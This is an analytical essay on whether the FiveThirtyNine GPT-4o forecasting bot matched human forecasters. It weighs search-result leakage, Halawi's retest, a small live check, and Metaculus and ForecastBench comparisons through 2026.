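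It would take far more leakage to make a clearly weaker forecaster look as good as the crowd. In the experiment by El Lahib and colleagues, the model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read only pages with major signals or direct answers, an improvement of 0.134 per question. Halawi and colleagues' system had trailed the crowd by 0.03. To hide a gap of that size, leakage would have to help by 0.134 on more than a fifth of the questions.

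Could leakage be that common? Imagine a bot that reads 10 of the roughly 100 pages found for each question, picked at random. By the audit's figures, it would come across a direct answer on at most about 11% of questions, and at least a major signal on at most about 27%. So a gap of 0.03 is within reach, but only under assumptions that probably overstate the problem for FiveThirtyNine:

- The audit applied no further filter to Google's results, whereas CAIS discarded at least the obvious leaks.
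- The experiment gave the model nothing but leaky pages, on questions chosen because a direct answer was available. In practice, a bot reads a few leaky pages among many clean ones.
- Pages pick up leaks over time. In the audit, more than 46% of pages contained some later information for questions that opened in 2021 and 2022, but only 26.6% did for those from 2025. CAIS ran its test within about a year of GPT-4o's cutoff, so the lower figure is probably the better guide.

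On the other hand, the calculation leaves out biased rankings and GPT-4o's own knowledge, and the bot may have read more than 10 articles.

More careful systems leak too. Alur and colleagues found leaks in 1.65% of the search results in their retrodiction test. If the leaks were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 20 results per question would see at least one leak on 28% of questions. In the audit the leaks were clustered, which lowers that share, and many leaks reveal little. Still, a low leak rate per article is not enough to make a result safe when the lead amounts to about one question.

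FutureSearch has since built a test that does not use the live web. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes 1,417 questions paired with a frozen collection of 15 million documents, which AI agents search offline. This prevents later edits from reaching the forecaster, much as Zou and colleagues' news archive did in 2022. The model may already contain some answers from its training, so the tester also needs questions whose answers did not exist when the model was trained.

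## Did the result hold on other questions?

The bot did much worse on the only larger set of questions anyone is known to have tried. In September 2024, Danny Halawi ran CAIS's code, with the same models, prompts and retrieval, on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. He reported on X that the bot's Brier score was 0.195 and the crowd's was 0.141.

FiveThirtyNine's score of 0.195 on Halawi's questions is hard to compare with scores from other tests, because the questions differ. On LessWrong, one reader found it so bad that he wanted someone to check Halawi's method, and another answered that Manifold advertises its own 0.17 as very good. The crowd also scored worse on Halawi's questions than on CAIS's (0.141 against 0.095), which suggests that Halawi's were harder or that the forecasts came earlier in each question's life. The gap between bot and crowd was 0.0047 in CAIS's test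 before scaling and 0.054 in Halawi's.

Always answering 50% scores 0.25. On Halawi's questions, the crowd improved on that by 0.109 and the bot by 0.055, or half as much. On CAIS's questions, the unscaled bot had achieved 97% of the crowd's improvement. Even "half" may overstate the bot's skill. If a little over a quarter of Halawi's questions resolved Yes, someone who gave that share as the probability every time would have matched the bot's score of about 0.195. Halawi did not report what share resolved Yes.

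A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the difference in squared error has a standard deviation of 0.2 per question, as assumed earlier for CAIS's test, the standard error on 324 questions is 0.011, and the gap is almost five times that. If the standard deviation were twice as large, the gap would still be 2.4 standard errors. Platt scaling would not have closed the gap. It is unclear whether Halawi applied it, but in CAIS's test it improved the bot's score by only 0.0065, about an eighth of the gap here.

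The reason the two tests gave different results is less clear. Halawi's questions opened after GPT-4o's stated cutoff, so the model's training data was less likely to contain answers. But he used CAIS's retrieval, so any leaks through the search engine could have helped the bot in his test too. Question difficulty may explain more of the difference. When the news shows that an outcome is nearly settled, a bot's forecast will be close to the crowd's, but there is more room for poor judgment when the outcome is still open.

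The retest has serious limits. Halawi posted it as a social media thread, not a paper, and does not seem to have documented how he chose the questions or the forecast dates. He had also built a competing system. Astral Codex Ten and FutureSearch both reported his finding, but neither repeated the test, so they add no independent support. CAIS's researchers answered critics on leakage and on the word "superhuman", but they do not appear to have published a reply to Halawi's numbers. His result is still the strongest direct evidence on the claim, because he used nearly twice as many questions as CAIS and found a gap much larger than the statistical noise.

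### Ten live questions

Gwern Branwen wanted to see forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knew yet, not just retests on past ones. Oliver Habryka offered to bet that the bot would do worse on such questions than CAIS had claimed.

On September 16, 2024, a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in forecasting tried a small version of this on the public website. The physicist took five Metaculus questions that were about to close, reworded some for clarity, and compared the bot's answers with the crowd's. All five appear to have resolved No. The one that came closest to resolving Yes was about SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, which the governor vetoed on September 29.

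| Would this happen before October 1, 2024? | Bot | Crowd | Bot's squared error | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dollar closes at 0.935 euros or more | 65% | 1% | 0.4225 | 0.0001 |
| The US health secretary declares an mpox emergency | 20% | 5% | 0.0400 | 0.0025 |
| Armed conflict between China and the US, Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines kills a soldier | 30% | 1% | 0.0900 | 0.0001 |
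| SB 1047 becomes law | 75% | 50% | 0.5625 | 0.2500 |
| Russia completely bans YouTube | 60% | 2% | 0.3600 | 0.0004 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.295** | **0.051** |

The bot would have scored better by answering 50% every time. It did worst relative to the crowd on a question about the dollar, which was worth about 0.90 euros with two weeks to go.

The physicist also tested the bot on five questions from Manifold. The bot gave Jimmy Carter a 35% chance of reaching his 100th birthday, two weeks away, while Manifold's traders gave him 95%. He did. The bot gave a large interest rate cut a 15% chance, against 52% on Manifold, and the Federal Reserve made the cut two days later. Over the five questions, the bot's Brier score works out at about 0.40 and Manifold's at 0.19. The bot was further from the outcome than the human forecasters on all ten questions, though on one, about Manchester City's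 league position, both were badly wrong and only three percentage points apart.

If two forecasters were equally good, one of them would win all ten questions about once in 500 tries. But that calculation assumes a random sample, and the physicist picked these questions by hand. They were also about to resolve, and CAIS had said the bot does poorly on such questions. The check is therefore weak evidence about the bot's average performance over a question's whole life, but it does show that the weakness CAIS disclosed was large. A forecaster who gives 60% to something the crowd puts at 2% will score much worse than the crowd on any set with many nearly settled questions.

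Some of the bot's answers were inconsistent with each other. When asked whether Iran would possess a nuclear weapon before various years, it sometimes gave lower probabilities for later deadlines, even when the question was whether Iran would *ever* have possessed one. Five runs of the 2090 question gave answers from 30% to 60%. Astral Codex Ten found a similar failure with Próspera, a small charter city in Honduras. The bot gave a 35% chance that the city's population would reach 1,000 in 2027 and the same chance that it would reach 100,000 in 2028.

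### The tournament that FiveThirtyNine could have entered

A suitable public test was already running when CAIS released its bot. In July 2024, Metaculus had opened the first of four quarterly tournaments for forecasting bots, each with $30,000 in prizes. It invited both beginners and experienced developers. Every day it released 5 to 10 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for 24 hours. It hid the community prediction while a question was open and scored only the forecast in place when the question closed.

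This design avoids most of the problems with CAIS's test. The outcomes have not happened yet, so no article can reveal them. The community prediction is hidden, so bots cannot copy it, and the forecast date is the same for everyone. The physicist who ran the live check asked why CAIS did not enter. There is no sign that CAIS ever entered, or that Metaculus invited it individually.

Traders on Manifold bet on whether anyone would find substantive issues with the claim before 2025, and they were skeptical by mid-September. Published accounts of the dispute do not report how the market resolved. The resolution would be weak evidence, because the person who writes a Manifold question normally decides the answer.

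Metaculus enters its own bots in competition with other bots, and their design is similar to FiveThirtyNine's but simpler. They give a language model a news summary and a single prompt, which asks for the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario for No, a scenario for Yes, and then a probability. The version built on GPT-4o came fourth among the bots in the third quarter of 2024. A plain GPT-4o bot was therefore a strong entrant by the standards of the time, and FiveThirtyNine plausibly would have been one too. This ranking doesn't show how such bots compared with people.

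### Bots against professionals

In each season below, Metaculus set a team of the best bots against a team of its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their records on the site. The Pro Forecasters are a different benchmark from both the community prediction and the superforecasters.

Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is then

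100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bots averaged −11.3 in the first match, which is the score they would get if they gave the actual outcome a probability of about 62.5% whenever the Pros gave it 70%.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores up to spring 2026, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the latest season.

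| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 (inferred from the p-value of 0.935) |

The Pros won clearly in three of the first four matches, and then the gap nearly vanished. The last two results are much more informative than CAIS's lead of one question, though they don't prove that the teams are equal. The spring interval rules out anything close to the deficits of 2025, and most of the remaining uncertainty is about which side is slightly ahead.

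The bots have improved unevenly. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. On yes-or-no questions, the only kind in CAIS's test, the bots scored −2.51. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot that season, but Wilson reports that only four did by summer. Adding weaker bots to the team lowered its score sharply, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

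### Where GPT-4o stands against the crowd

The bots that matched the Pros in 2026 used newer models, often several at once, and did more elaborate research. We therefore can't tell from their scores whether a GPT-4o bot matched the Metaculus crowd in the 2024 test.

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) includes a ranking that bears more directly on GPT-4o. Metaculus runs major models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and scores them as the questions resolve. The models get current news, and each submission combines five forecasts. Metaculus sets GPT-4o's score at zero and places the community prediction and the Pros on the same scale. By May 2026 the best models were close to the community prediction but about 16 points behind the Pros. Metaculus described that gap as roughly the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025.

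So on live questions, GPT-4o with a simple prompt was far behind models that had only just come close to the crowd. To make up the difference, FiveThirtyNine's longer prompt would probably have had to add more points per question than the best custom systems did in Metaculus's fall 2025 tournament, where the top five beat a plain bot by 5 to 11. The physicist's experiments showed no sign of such a large effect. On whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030, for example, the full bot gave 18%, and the same prompt without any articles gave 20%.

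This comparison is indirect. The two scoring scales may not match exactly, and GPT-4o's training data was out of date by the time Metaculus ran some of these questions, which makes the model look worse than it was in 2024. But the ranking agrees with Halawi's retest and doesn't depend on his choice of questions.

The Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots compete as individuals, is a looser comparison. de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, 2026 a bot led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that enters a bot, and he likens these standings to exhibition results. How good a rank looks also depends on which entrants are counted. One of Metaculus's plain bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions,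 which is below the middle. The fall 2026 Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

### Parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

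A program generates half of ForecastBench's questions from data series such as share prices, and machines have a large advantage on these because they can look up base rates. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on that half, and was the first named system to do so.

The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges an unusual weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters and the newest systems answered different questions, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains that the benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty, but the result is only as good as the difficulty estimates. The institute says its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

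Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated, whereas they normally discuss their forecasts and revise them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its point about teamwork is sound, because a median of separate forecasts leaves out what people learn from one another.

Forecasters that are shown market prices can also copy them. In an earlier analysis, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August 11, 2026, and found none that had clearly done better than the market prices, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so a forecaster could get much of the way to parity on these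 questions by copying the price.

Metaculus's matches between bots and Pros are a useful cross-check, because both sides answer the same questions and the Pros' forecasts are hidden. Metaculus reports that a bot entered as "cassi", presumably from the same company, finished behind all ten Pros in the spring 2026 match. However, the margins were small enough to be due to chance, and the system may have improved since.

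By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions, citing ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026 to replace the two-year-old baseline, but it does not appear to have published results yet.
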